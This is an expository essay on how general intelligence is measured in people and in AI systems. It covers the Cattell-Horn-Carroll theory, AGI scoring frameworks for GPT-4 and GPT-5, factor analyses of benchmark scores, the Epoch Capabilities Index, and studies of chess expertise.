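John Horn, a student of Cattell's, added more broad abilities to the original pair. The psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results and in 1993 proposed a hierarchy with three levels. Kevin McGrew then combined the Cattell-Horn and Carroll models into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes McGrew's version, which has more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, 16 broad ones in the middle, and g, the general factor, at the top. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, short-term memory, processing speed,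 smell and touch. Horn never accepted that a general factor exists.

Several of the broad abilities resemble the four ingredients of machine intelligence. Processing speed and short-term memory correspond to processing capacity. Comprehension-knowledge (the model's name for crystallised ability) resembles learned pattern recognition, and long-term storage resembles accumulated experience. Fluid reasoning overlaps with the use of knowledge, but it also covers problems where knowledge hardly helps. No broad ability corresponds to communicability, though reading and writing comes closest.

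Working memory and mental speed make up processing capacity, and working memory correlates more strongly with intelligence in people. Sheppard and Vernon reviewed 172 studies in 2008 and found an average correlation of about 0.24 between intelligence and speed on simple mental tasks. In a 2005 meta-analysis of 86 samples, Ackerman, Beier and Boyle estimated the correlation between working memory and g at 0.48. The gap is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because only the second figure is corrected for measurement error.

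Some psychologists had claimed that working memory and g were practically the same thing, but a correlation of 0.48 is much too low to support that. Kane, Hambrick and Conway replied that studies with several tests of each ability give a correlation of about 0.72 between working memory and fluid reasoning. Even at 0.72, each accounts for only about half of the differences between people in the other. These correlations don't show that making someone's mind faster, or their working memory larger, would make them reason better.

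### Whether g is a cause or a summary

Spearman's g later became associated with the idea of a mental energy that every task draws on. If this idea is right, g causes the correlations between tests. Other theorists have described several ways the same correlations could arise without such an energy.

Godfrey Thomson, a British contemporary of Spearman's, suggested that the mind has a large number of small elements and that each test uses a sample of them. Suppose there are 100 independent elements and every test uses 50 at random. Any two tests will then share about 25 elements, so their scores will have a correlation of about 25/50, or 0.5. With twenty such tests, factor analysis would find a strong general factor, although almost certainly no element is used in all twenty.

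According to the theory of mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues published in 2006, growth in one ability helps others grow. A child with a larger vocabulary understands more of the arithmetic lesson, and practice in arithmetic helps with puzzles. Even if the abilities were unrelated at the start, after some years the children who are ahead in one tend to be ahead in the rest.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. They think each test requires both specific skills and general processes, such as keeping attention on the task. Someone weak in these general processes will do badly on many different tests, however good their specific skills are.

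In all three theories, g summarizes test scores without causing them, much as a price index summarizes prices. All three also predict that the correlations between scores will be positive, so finding positive correlations can't settle which theory is right. A better test would be to weaken one ability and see which others suffer. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that researchers can't ethically do this to a person's working memory. It is possible with an AI system, for someone who has enough access to it.

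### How GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored in 2025

AI researchers have debated general intelligence mostly without using the psychological research on human tests. An important exception is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025), which used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model to score language models. McGrew was one of its 33 authors. The paper defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult's mind. It scores ten abilities, each out of 10 points, and leaves out physical ones such as movement and touch. A system that scored 100% would count as generally intelligent.

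OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Storing new memories | 0 | 0 | 0 |
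| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **30** |

At least 12 of the 30 points came from handling images and sound. They include all 10 points gained in vision and hearing, because Hendrycks and colleagues treated GPT-4 as unable to see or hear. They also include the 2 points gained in working memory, because both models had full marks for holding text in mind and GPT-5 gained only on tasks that involved pictures or combined different kinds of input. These gains make a system more useful, but they resemble giving a person a new sense and don't fit easily into any of the four ingredients.

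Reasoning and mathematics account for another 13 points. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people believe. It got half marks for induction, which means finding the rule behind a set of examples, and none for adaptation. The example test for adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person has to infer the rule for sorting cards from being told "right" or "wrong". The reasoning gain could come from better weights, more thinking compute, or both. GPT-5 can spend a long time on intermediate steps before it answers, so the comparison changed both at once.

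The labels can also mislead about where a gain came from. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute GPT-4's lower reading and writing marks partly to its small context window, which made long documents difficult. GPT-5's larger window therefore raised its reading score, although what had increased was processing capacity. The working memory score for text didn't change, because it was already at the maximum.

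There was no gain in three abilities. For speed, both models got full marks for reading, writing and simple arithmetic, and none for the seven other tasks, such as reacting to a picture or moving a pointer. Because GPT-5 already has full marks for writing speed, a chip that made it write 14 times faster would not raise its score. For storing new memories, both models scored zero on tasks such as recalling the ending of a novel draft that the user had shown them the day before. For retrieval, both could quickly list many ideas on a subject, but they scored zero for avoiding invented facts. One test question is about the key strategy that Napoleon used to win his South African campaign, although he never fought in South Africa.

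A model that scores zero may still have some of the ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites earlier research reporting that GPT-4 solved new problems in mathematics, medicine and law, yet GPT-4 scores zero for reasoning here. Each ability is worth only a few whole points, so even a large improvement may not change the score if it falls short of the next point. The scores also depend on human judgement, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and examples instead of a fixed set of questions, and expect different graders to make their own estimates.

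These figures are a year old, and updated scores are hard to find. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* took its scores for a leading AI system from the 2025 table. At least one of the zeros is probably out of date. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments. It scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that rival developers couldn't use. Even the lower score strongly suggests some ability to adapt, though the puzzles differ from the card-sorting test.

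### Google DeepMind's comparison with people

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues proposed a different set of ten abilities. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Under their framework, a system that can't take in a new fact has failed at learning, while one that takes it in and later loses it has failed at memory.

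Burnell and colleagues also want to compare AI systems with real people, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues rely on a description of a well-educated adult. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions as the AI system. The system's result for each ability would be the percentage of those people it beats. If 640 out of 1,000 people score lower on the reasoning tasks, the system is at the 64th percentile for reasoning. The results would form a profile of ten percentiles, with no total. So far this is only a proposal, illustrated with imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are still missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

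Processing speed is not among the ten abilities. Burnell and colleagues accept that speed is partly mental, because a good method reaches the answer sooner, but it also depends on chips and network connections. They therefore recommend measuring response speed separately, across all the abilities. This treats a faster chip more sensibly than a single total score does. The fast variant in the earlier invented example would score higher on speed, but if some tasks had a time limit, it could also score higher on the abilities those tasks test.

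Once a system outperforms everyone in the sample on one ability, its percentile can't rise any further, even if the system keeps improving. A pocket calculator, for example, already beats nearly everyone at arithmetic, so a better calculator could not rank much higher.

Burnell and colleagues say that their framework measures what a system achieves and not how it does so, but they add that automatic pattern matching would not normally count as reasoning. These claims are in tension because a correct answer doesn't show whether the system reasoned or matched a pattern. Private test questions help, since a system can't have memorised them, but it may still have learned a pattern that covers them. Block raised the same difficulty on a larger scale with his conversation machine.

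### When a total hides a missing ability

Critics of the 57% figure object mainly to adding up equally weighted scores, because a system could score 90% while being unable to remember anything from one day to the next. Reynolds argues that this failure is much worse than slowness, because a slow system can still learn and reason given enough time, while a system that stores nothing can't build on its experience.

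Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, offers an alternative that penalises unevenness. It uses a family of averages:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^{\,p} + s_2^{\,p} + \dots + s_n^{\,p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

$s_1$ to $s_n$ are the scores for the $n$ abilities, each out of 100, and $p$ controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. At $p = 1$ the formula is the ordinary average. At $p = 0$ it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the $n$th root. At $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down further. Suppose one system scores 50 in each of two abilities and another scores 90 and 10. The first gets 50 on all three averages, while the second gets 50, 30 and 18.

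Fourati's final score is the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. Hendrycks and colleagues now give 57% rather than 58% as GPT-5's starting figure.

The size of the fall depends heavily on how the calculation treats zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other nine scores are. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with, in effect, a millionth of full marks. Using 1% of full marks instead raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to about 39% and its final score from 24% to about 36%, without changing any test result. Nobody can measure an ability finely enough to tell a millionth from a hundredth, so 24% is no more objective than 57%.

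As support, Fourati points out that two settings of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of the puzzle test, and that 24% is closer to these scores than 58% is. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different quantities and could be close by coincidence.

Reynolds proposes different weights instead of a different average. The weights reflect how strongly each ability loads on g in people, along with some judgement about which abilities the other abilities depend on. Reasoning gets 14%, general knowledge and mathematics get 13% each, working memory gets 12%, reading and writing together get 12%, vision and hearing get 8% each, storing and retrieving memories get 7% each, and speed gets 6%. Reynolds calls these numbers illustrative. Applied to the 2025 results, they raise GPT-4's score to about 30% and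 GPT-5's to about 64%. They also reduce the penalty for having no long-term storage from 10 points to 7, although Reynolds's argument requires a larger penalty.

Ordinary intelligence tests can miss the same gap in a person. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards Molaison could hardly form lasting memories of new events. Two years later he scored 112 on an IQ test, above the average of 100, as Scoville and Milner reported in 1957. The score was accurate for the abilities the test covered, but it didn't show that he couldn't live independently.

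The critics are therefore right about the total, but the replacements they propose also depend on someone deciding how much weight to give each ability. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede this: they describe their weights as one option among many, warn that the total could be misleading, and recommend publishing all ten scores.

Despite the warning, people still read the total as a distance to general intelligence. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, wrote that AI was already halfway there. Adam Khoja also co-authored the original scores. But a point for storage may take far more work than a point for hearing. ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다*, a news report on the framework, says the researchers believe that only continual learning needs a breakthrough, while hearing lags mainly because companies have given it low priority. If so, the last ten points could take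 longer than the previous thirty. Khoja forecast a 50% chance that a system would score at least 95% by the end of 2028. When the essay was later reposted, he said that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast, but he gave no new scores.

### Why machine abilities can come apart

A person who can do calculus can almost always remember yesterday's conversation, whereas GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories. People's abilities tend to go together for reasons that mostly don't apply to language models. People share a body plan and a long childhood in which abilities develop side by side. Reynolds adds that they can also compensate for a weakness, as when someone whose working memory suffers under stress concentrates on the essentials or falls back on what they know well. A language model's developers decide which abilities to build. They can add hearing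 without improving memory, or train a model on a million mathematics problems without teaching it to recognise a tune.

The same test result can mean different things for a person and a language model. A vocabulary test works for people partly because nobody studies the whole dictionary. Someone who knows "ephemeral" has usually seen it a few times and worked out the meaning, so knowing the word is evidence of an ability to learn from context. A language model has seen it many thousands of times in training, so its correct answer is only weak evidence of how well it would learn a new word from two examples. Similarly, repeating a list of seven digits takes effort for a person, but a model can reread the list in its context window.

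Human tests are efficient because people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others. An hour of questions samples only a few skills, but the scores help predict many others, as well as success at school and at work. A tester can't assume that an AI system's strong result in one ability predicts its results in others. Finding out whether abilities rise together across AI models requires data on many models, and the answer may differ from the human one.

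Aguilera Briones considers it an open question whether items adapted from human tests measure the same thing in machines, and notes that the items' success with people can't settle it. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes a case where they apparently measured something different. Researchers ranked language models by their answers to psychological questionnaires made for people, then by their behaviour on tasks chosen to match. The two rankings disagreed, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. The questionnaires measure attitudes, so the result doesn't carry over directly to tests of reasoning or memory. But a model that gives the same answers every time could still show such a mismatch, because consistency shows only that the score is stable.

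## What the correlations among AI benchmark scores show

Researchers can apply factor analysis to AI by substituting models for people and benchmarks for mental tests. They make a table of scores with one row per model and one column per benchmark, then look for a general factor in the correlations between the columns.

### Why models are unusual test-takers

Release dates alone can produce a general factor. Suppose one model from 2023 scores 30% in programming and 40% in history, and another scores 40% in programming and 30% in history. One model from 2025 scores 80% in programming and 90% in history, and another scores 90% in programming and 80% in history. Within each year, the model with the higher programming score has the lower history score. Across all four models, however, the programming and history scores have a correlation of 0.92, because both newer models outscore both older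 ones in both subjects.

The effect is large in real data. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, which covers 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, release date accounts for between 47% and 72% of the differences in scores on the five main benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, warns that benchmarks with results from models spanning many years tend to correlate more strongly for this reason.

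Models are also less independent of one another than people are. Most learned from overlapping collections of internet text, and many are slightly altered copies of other models. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models from a public website and kept only 591 in their main analysis, mostly because many of the others were near-duplicates.

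Developers also work to raise their scores on popular benchmarks. If a company sets out to improve ten scores and succeeds, the scores will rise together even if the tasks have nothing in common.

### How strong the general factor is

The first large studies disagreed about the number of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three: comprehension (tasks such as summarising news articles), reasoning (mathematics problems and abstract patterns) and language modelling (predicting the next token). Together they accounted for 82% of the differences between models.

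These factors overlapped only partly. Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51, but reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling. A single general ability can't easily explain that, since that ability would have to rise and fall at the same time. But 29 models are very few for a factor analysis, and 17 of them came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. The three factors also reproduced the actual correlations poorly, and none of the models is newer than March 2023.

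Ilić and Gignac found a much stronger general factor in their 591 models. They used 12 tests, most of them multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people, and the general factor accounted for about 66% of the differences between models, compared with 40% to 50% in people. They had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general factor, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, but the analysis with four gave impossible results. They found only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge with reading.

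Part of the difference between models and people comes from the tests. Models don't get tired, so a test can have thousands of questions. This makes the scores more reliable, and reliable scores correlate more strongly. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was only 0.63. The tests also covered a narrower range of abilities than a full set of human tests, with no spatial tasks. The three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so a model's score on law and ethics very closely predicted its score on health.

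Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" because they considered it an open question whether the models showed intelligence or only achievement, meaning mastery of what they had learned. Correlations can't settle this, because a model could score higher on all 12 tests either by having absorbed more textbooks or by reasoning better.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a similar pattern with a newer and more varied set of tests. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, they report that one factor accounted for 75% of the differences among 156 models on ten benchmarks. They then gave ten models three tests from neuropsychology, the study of how brain function affects behaviour: the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, matrix puzzles in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a three-by-three pattern, and a task in which the test-taker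 searches boxes for hidden tokens without opening the same box needlessly. The models' average scores on these three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on ordinary benchmarks.

But scores on the picture version of the matrix puzzles, a standard measure of fluid reasoning in people, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the benchmark average. With ten models at most, that figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The token search is clearer evidence that a model with a high benchmark average can still have a weakness. In one version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only pictures of the boxes, and 0.99 when it also received text that repeated information in the pictures.

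Percentages from different studies are not directly comparable. Some researchers use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. Unlike factor analysis, it also counts differences due to test-specific abilities and chance, so it tends to give higher percentages. In the invented table of four human tests, g accounts for 55% of the differences in scores and the first principal component for about 65%.

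The choice of benchmarks matters even more. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the first principal component explains 90% of the variance in scores on five popular benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that it explains about half in a more varied collection.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also argues that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived. Its evidence comes from four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming.

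| Release period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024, with reasoning models | 4 | 64% |

A change in how developers improve models could plausibly explain such a fall. Until 2024, they mainly made models larger, which raised all four scores together. Training a model to reason at length helps much more with competition mathematics than with remembering facts, so it could raise some scores more than others.

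The 64% is very weak evidence for this. If four models had random scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance on average, because so few points always lie fairly close to some line. With eight models, random scores would give less than 50%, so the earlier 92% is well above chance. The paper warns that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

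When the paper adds the models one after another instead of splitting them into periods, the first component always accounts for more than 90% of the differences in scores. Release dates explain only part of this. Removing the time trend from the scores on five benchmarks lowers the first component's share from 90% to 77%. Models that score well for their release date in one subject therefore tend to do so in the others.

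The paper reports that after subtracting the first component, most of the benchmarks correlate negatively with one another, with an average correlation of −0.24, and it takes this as another sign of specialisation. Most of this negative correlation results from the subtraction itself. Subtracting something close to a model's average from its five scores leaves five numbers that add up to roughly zero, so if some are high, the others must be low. With equal weights and equal spreads, the average correlation would be −0.25 for any set of models.

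Two pairs of benchmarks still correlate positively after the general factor is subtracted: competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school mathematics with programming. This suggests some narrower abilities in addition to the general factor, but the sample is only 19 models.

### One ability or many

Epoch AI also looked for dimensions beyond the first component and found one that barely stood out from chance. Models that score high on it are good at long computer tasks, such as office work in a simulated company, but relatively weak on video and the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI named this dimension "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, while GPT-5 was at the opposite end.

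Epoch AI offers two explanations for the much larger general dimension. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each need their own work, but developers improve them all at the same time because customers want them all. Similarly, if rich schools hire better French teachers and better swimming coaches, their pupils' results in French and swimming will rise together, although neither skill helps with the other.

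The abilities of AI systems have sometimes been narrow and sometimes broad. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict ordinary web text, yet they outperformed programs that researchers had built for specific language tasks.

Claudiness slightly favours the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and long computer tasks, and that focus did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence. Epoch gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on specialised training material, which would be less necessary if a single ability raised scores on everything. But developers might buy that material even if its benefits spread widely.

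Model size is another possible source of the general factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, studied 4,395 models on 19 tasks. One factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance among the tasks, and larger models scored higher on it. Kearns concluded that the factor mainly reflected the number of weights in a model.

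Kearns's own figures support only part of that conclusion. Size explained less than half (about 47%) of the differences in factor scores. After Kearns removed the effect of size from the task scores, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48.

The dominant factor disappeared when Kearns assumed that the relationship between ability and score follows an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. Three main factors replaced it, accounting for 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance. This happened even in a version that left out model size, so the assumed curve did more than size to break up the general factor. Even if size fully explained the general factor, we still wouldn't know what had improved, because a larger network can store more patterns but also does more computation for every token.

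To tell whether benchmark scores reflect a single ability or several separate ones, Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data. A strong correlation between that benchmark and the general dimension would favour a single ability. But developers don't publish everything they train on, so outsiders can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models fail also attract more attention than others, which would make separate abilities look more common than they are.

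Researchers can also test how well a few results predict performance on other tasks. For *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected 65 models' answers to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. Their method estimates a general ability and several narrower ones for each model. Given a model's answers to 16 well-chosen questions, it predicted the model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. A method that estimated only one ability per model was less accurate.

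A single dimension captures a lot about benchmark scores but leaves out something useful. However, the main analysis excludes reasoning models. Good predictions are also possible whether or not the skills being tested depend on a shared ability. If every developer trains for the same list of skills, success at one will predict success at the others, even if the skills are unrelated.

A stronger test would be to train one ability and measure whether the others change. A developer could take one model, train a copy of it further on competition mathematics alone, and compare the two on law, spatial puzzles and a few newly invented tasks. Scores should rise on everything if there is a single ability, but only on mathematics and closely related subjects if there are many. The result might well lie in between, and repeating the experiment with other subjects would show which skills improve when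 others are trained.

### One number for general capability

Epoch AI uses the strong correlations to combine many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its analysis the median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and programming. The index relies on item response theory, a method that test designers use to compare people who have answered different questions. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, gives its formula:

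$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores on the benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

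A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best predict all the known scores. Two models can therefore get comparable capability values without having taken the same benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores for each model.

Running the curve backwards converts a score $s$ into units of capability above or below the benchmark's difficulty. If the slope is 1, the conversion is:

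$$C_m - D_b = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

A score of 27% gives ln(0.27/0.73), or about −1, and a score of 88% gives ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. Models with these scores are 3 units apart on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and 1.5 units apart on one with a slope of 2. Epoch AI stretches and shifts this scale for its published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, so these units are not index points. GPT-5 had 2.7 on an earlier version of the scale.

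The formula uses one symbol for a model's capability, whatever its source, so we cannot tell from a rise in the index which of the four ingredients improved.

### Four abilities and a comparison with people

A single number also cannot capture how people and models differ. Most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many models do better on the science questions than on the puzzles, so no single scale of ability and difficulty can fit both groups.

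In September 2026 an extension of the index rated each test-taker on four abilities instead of one. Benchmarks draw on these abilities to different degrees, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The extension also treats nine groups of people as test-takers, including average adults, skilled generalists, subject experts and committees of experts.

Each ability takes its name from the benchmarks that depend on it most. Fluid intelligence covers abstract puzzles. Scientific knowledge and reasoning covers questions in subjects such as chemistry and biology. Agentic capability covers long tasks that a model carries out on its own, such as repairing software. The remaining ability covers older question-answering benchmarks.

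The best models outscored every human group on scientific knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts scored 81% and the best model scored 95%. The developers point out that such tests measure broad recall more than research ability, so of the four ingredients, the models lead mainly in learned pattern recognition.

The other comparisons were closer or less reliable. On agentic work, the best models roughly matched the skilled generalists. On fluid intelligence, they were probably ahead of average people but behind experts. People also scored higher on older question answering, but the benchmarks that best define that ability had no results for models released after mid-2024.

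All of these results depend on very little data. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, or about six scores per test-taker. At first, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. To get a stable answer, the developers assumed that experts do at least as well as less skilled people on every ability, and that a new model probably improves on the previous one in its family.

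The assumption about people is reasonable, but the one about models is a problem for judging whether a new release is more intelligent. When a model has few scores, the answer depends partly on the assumption, which only enough data can outweigh.

Even with both assumptions, four of the ten final runs reached a different solution that fits the scores equally well. In those runs, the best models are still below average people in fluid intelligence but about to overtake every human group in agentic work. The models' lead in scientific knowledge hardly changes, which makes it the most reliable of the four comparisons. It remains unclear whether models or average people rank higher in fluid intelligence.

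### Rating the tasks instead

ADeLe, a method that Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, rates the demands of each question instead of inferring abilities from correlations. It has written scales for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular subjects. A language model rates each question on every scale, starting at 0 for no demand. A question about the boiling point of water might get 1 for scientific knowledge and 0 for reasoning, while a hard physics problem might get 4 for both.

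A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right. If a model correctly answers most questions at level 2 for reasoning, half at level 3 and hardly any at level 4, its reasoning ability is 3. Adding other models to the comparison doesn't change this result, whereas it can change every number in a factor analysis. Krumdick and colleagues count 15 models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in the original data set.

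ADeLe is better than a benchmark average for finding out what improved. If a new model gains only on questions that demand a lot of knowledge and little reasoning, its average would rise just as it would after a gain in reasoning, whereas ADeLe would show that the gain was in knowledge.

However, the results depend on the quality of the scales and ratings. A question that requires reasoning from most test-takers may require only memory from a model whose training data included it, and the rating can't be used to detect this. If nearly all the questions that require a lot of reasoning also require a lot of knowledge, it is hard to tell whether a model failed because it lacked reasoning ability or knowledge.

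### Whether "how much more intelligent" has an answer

A ranking isn't enough to show that one gain was twice as large as another, or that progress is speeding up. Those claims require units of equal size, like the degrees on a thermometer, where going from 20 to 30 is the same increase as going from 30 to 40. Epoch AI claims something similar for its index, in which a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

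Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI capability has such units. A pupil who gets six out of ten in a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but not necessarily 50% better. According to Lewis, converting scores into the index's units doesn't solve this problem, because the sizes of the gaps come from the logistic curve, which Epoch AI chose by convention, and other curves can fit the data equally well.

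A small calculation supports this objection. Suppose three successive models score 27%, 50% and 88% on one benchmark. We can compare the logistic curve with the Gompertz curve, a lopsided S-shaped curve that approaches 100% more slowly than it leaves zero, and with the Gompertz curve's mirror image.

| Assumed curve | Gain from 27% to 50%, in units | Gain from 50% to 88%, in units | Second gain divided by first |
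|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Gompertz | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Mirror image of Gompertz | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

All three curves put the models in the same order, and each fits the three scores exactly. But the second gain is 1.4, 2.0 or 2.7 times as large as the first, depending on the curve. More benchmarks would help to choose between the curves only if all benchmarks' curves differed only in difficulty and slope, which Lewis doubts.

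Lewis accepts that the choice of curve matters little for the broad picture. Replacing the index values with ranks gives a similar graph of progress, because the two correlate at about 0.97.

Lewis is more worried about claims that progress has changed speed. The index began to rise faster in mid-2024, around the time the first reasoning models appeared. But researchers were also publishing many new benchmarks then, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. These have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. The index may therefore have begun to measure more of what the new models were good at, which would make an unchanged rate of progress look faster. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive, and a real acceleration could have happened at the same time.

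Lewis's case against amounts of general intelligence is convincing, but rankings aren't fully reliable either. As he acknowledges, the order of two models with different strengths depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the index includes. A ranking is most trustworthy when one model is ahead on nearly every benchmark.

It is easier to defend a figure for something more specific than intelligence. Going from 27% to 88% on a benchmark multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 20, whichever curve one prefers, though the figure applies only to that benchmark. In the invented month-long job, the notebook variant handled 342 invoices correctly, 90% more than the original's 180. The firm can use this figure to decide what the system is worth without working out whether it is 90% more intelligent.

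## Experiments that change how much a system thinks

Experiments can separate the effects of better learned patterns from those of more computation by keeping one fixed and changing the other, which correlations among benchmark scores can't do. Board games suit this well because a player can choose a move at a glance or after long analysis, and each way of playing can be rated by its results against other players.

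### What a chess master sees

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied how chess players of different strengths choose a move. According to *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973), he found no large difference in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. Masters were better mainly because they thought of good moves early, while weaker players spent much of their time analysing bad ones. De Groot judged that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

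Chase and Simon repeated de Groot's best-known experiment with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. In positions taken from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

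The master therefore didn't simply have a larger memory. Chase and Simon proposed that masters remember familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, much as a reader remembers words instead of letters. If short-term memory holds about five items and a master recalls 20 pieces, each item must contain about four pieces. Remembering whole games does not explain the result. In a further test, the master recognised four of nine new positions but recalled them hardly better than the other five (83% against 79%).

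One master is a very small sample, and later studies corrected part of the finding. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined 28 samples from chess, music, programming and other fields. Expertise correlated at 0.41 with recall of random material, or 0.29 after correcting for unpublished studies. The chunk theory can explain this small advantage, because a few familiar groups appear by chance even on a shuffled board.

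Learned patterns affect how well people play chess as well as how well they remember positions. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes research by Bilalić and colleagues on players who specialise in particular openings. These players solved problems much better in positions from their own openings than in positions from openings they didn't play. The difference was about one standard deviation in skill, so a grandmaster in an unfamiliar opening would play like a master. Each player's mental speed and working memory were the same in both cases, and only the stock of relevant patterns differed.

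### What fast games can show

Blitz chess limits each player to five minutes for the whole game, which cuts their thinking time but leaves their knowledge the same. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) compared players' blitz results with their ordinary ratings. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in ratings, although players had less than 5% of the normal time. Burns concluded that much of chess skill depends on fast processes such as recognition, but that search (working through possible moves and replies) is also important.

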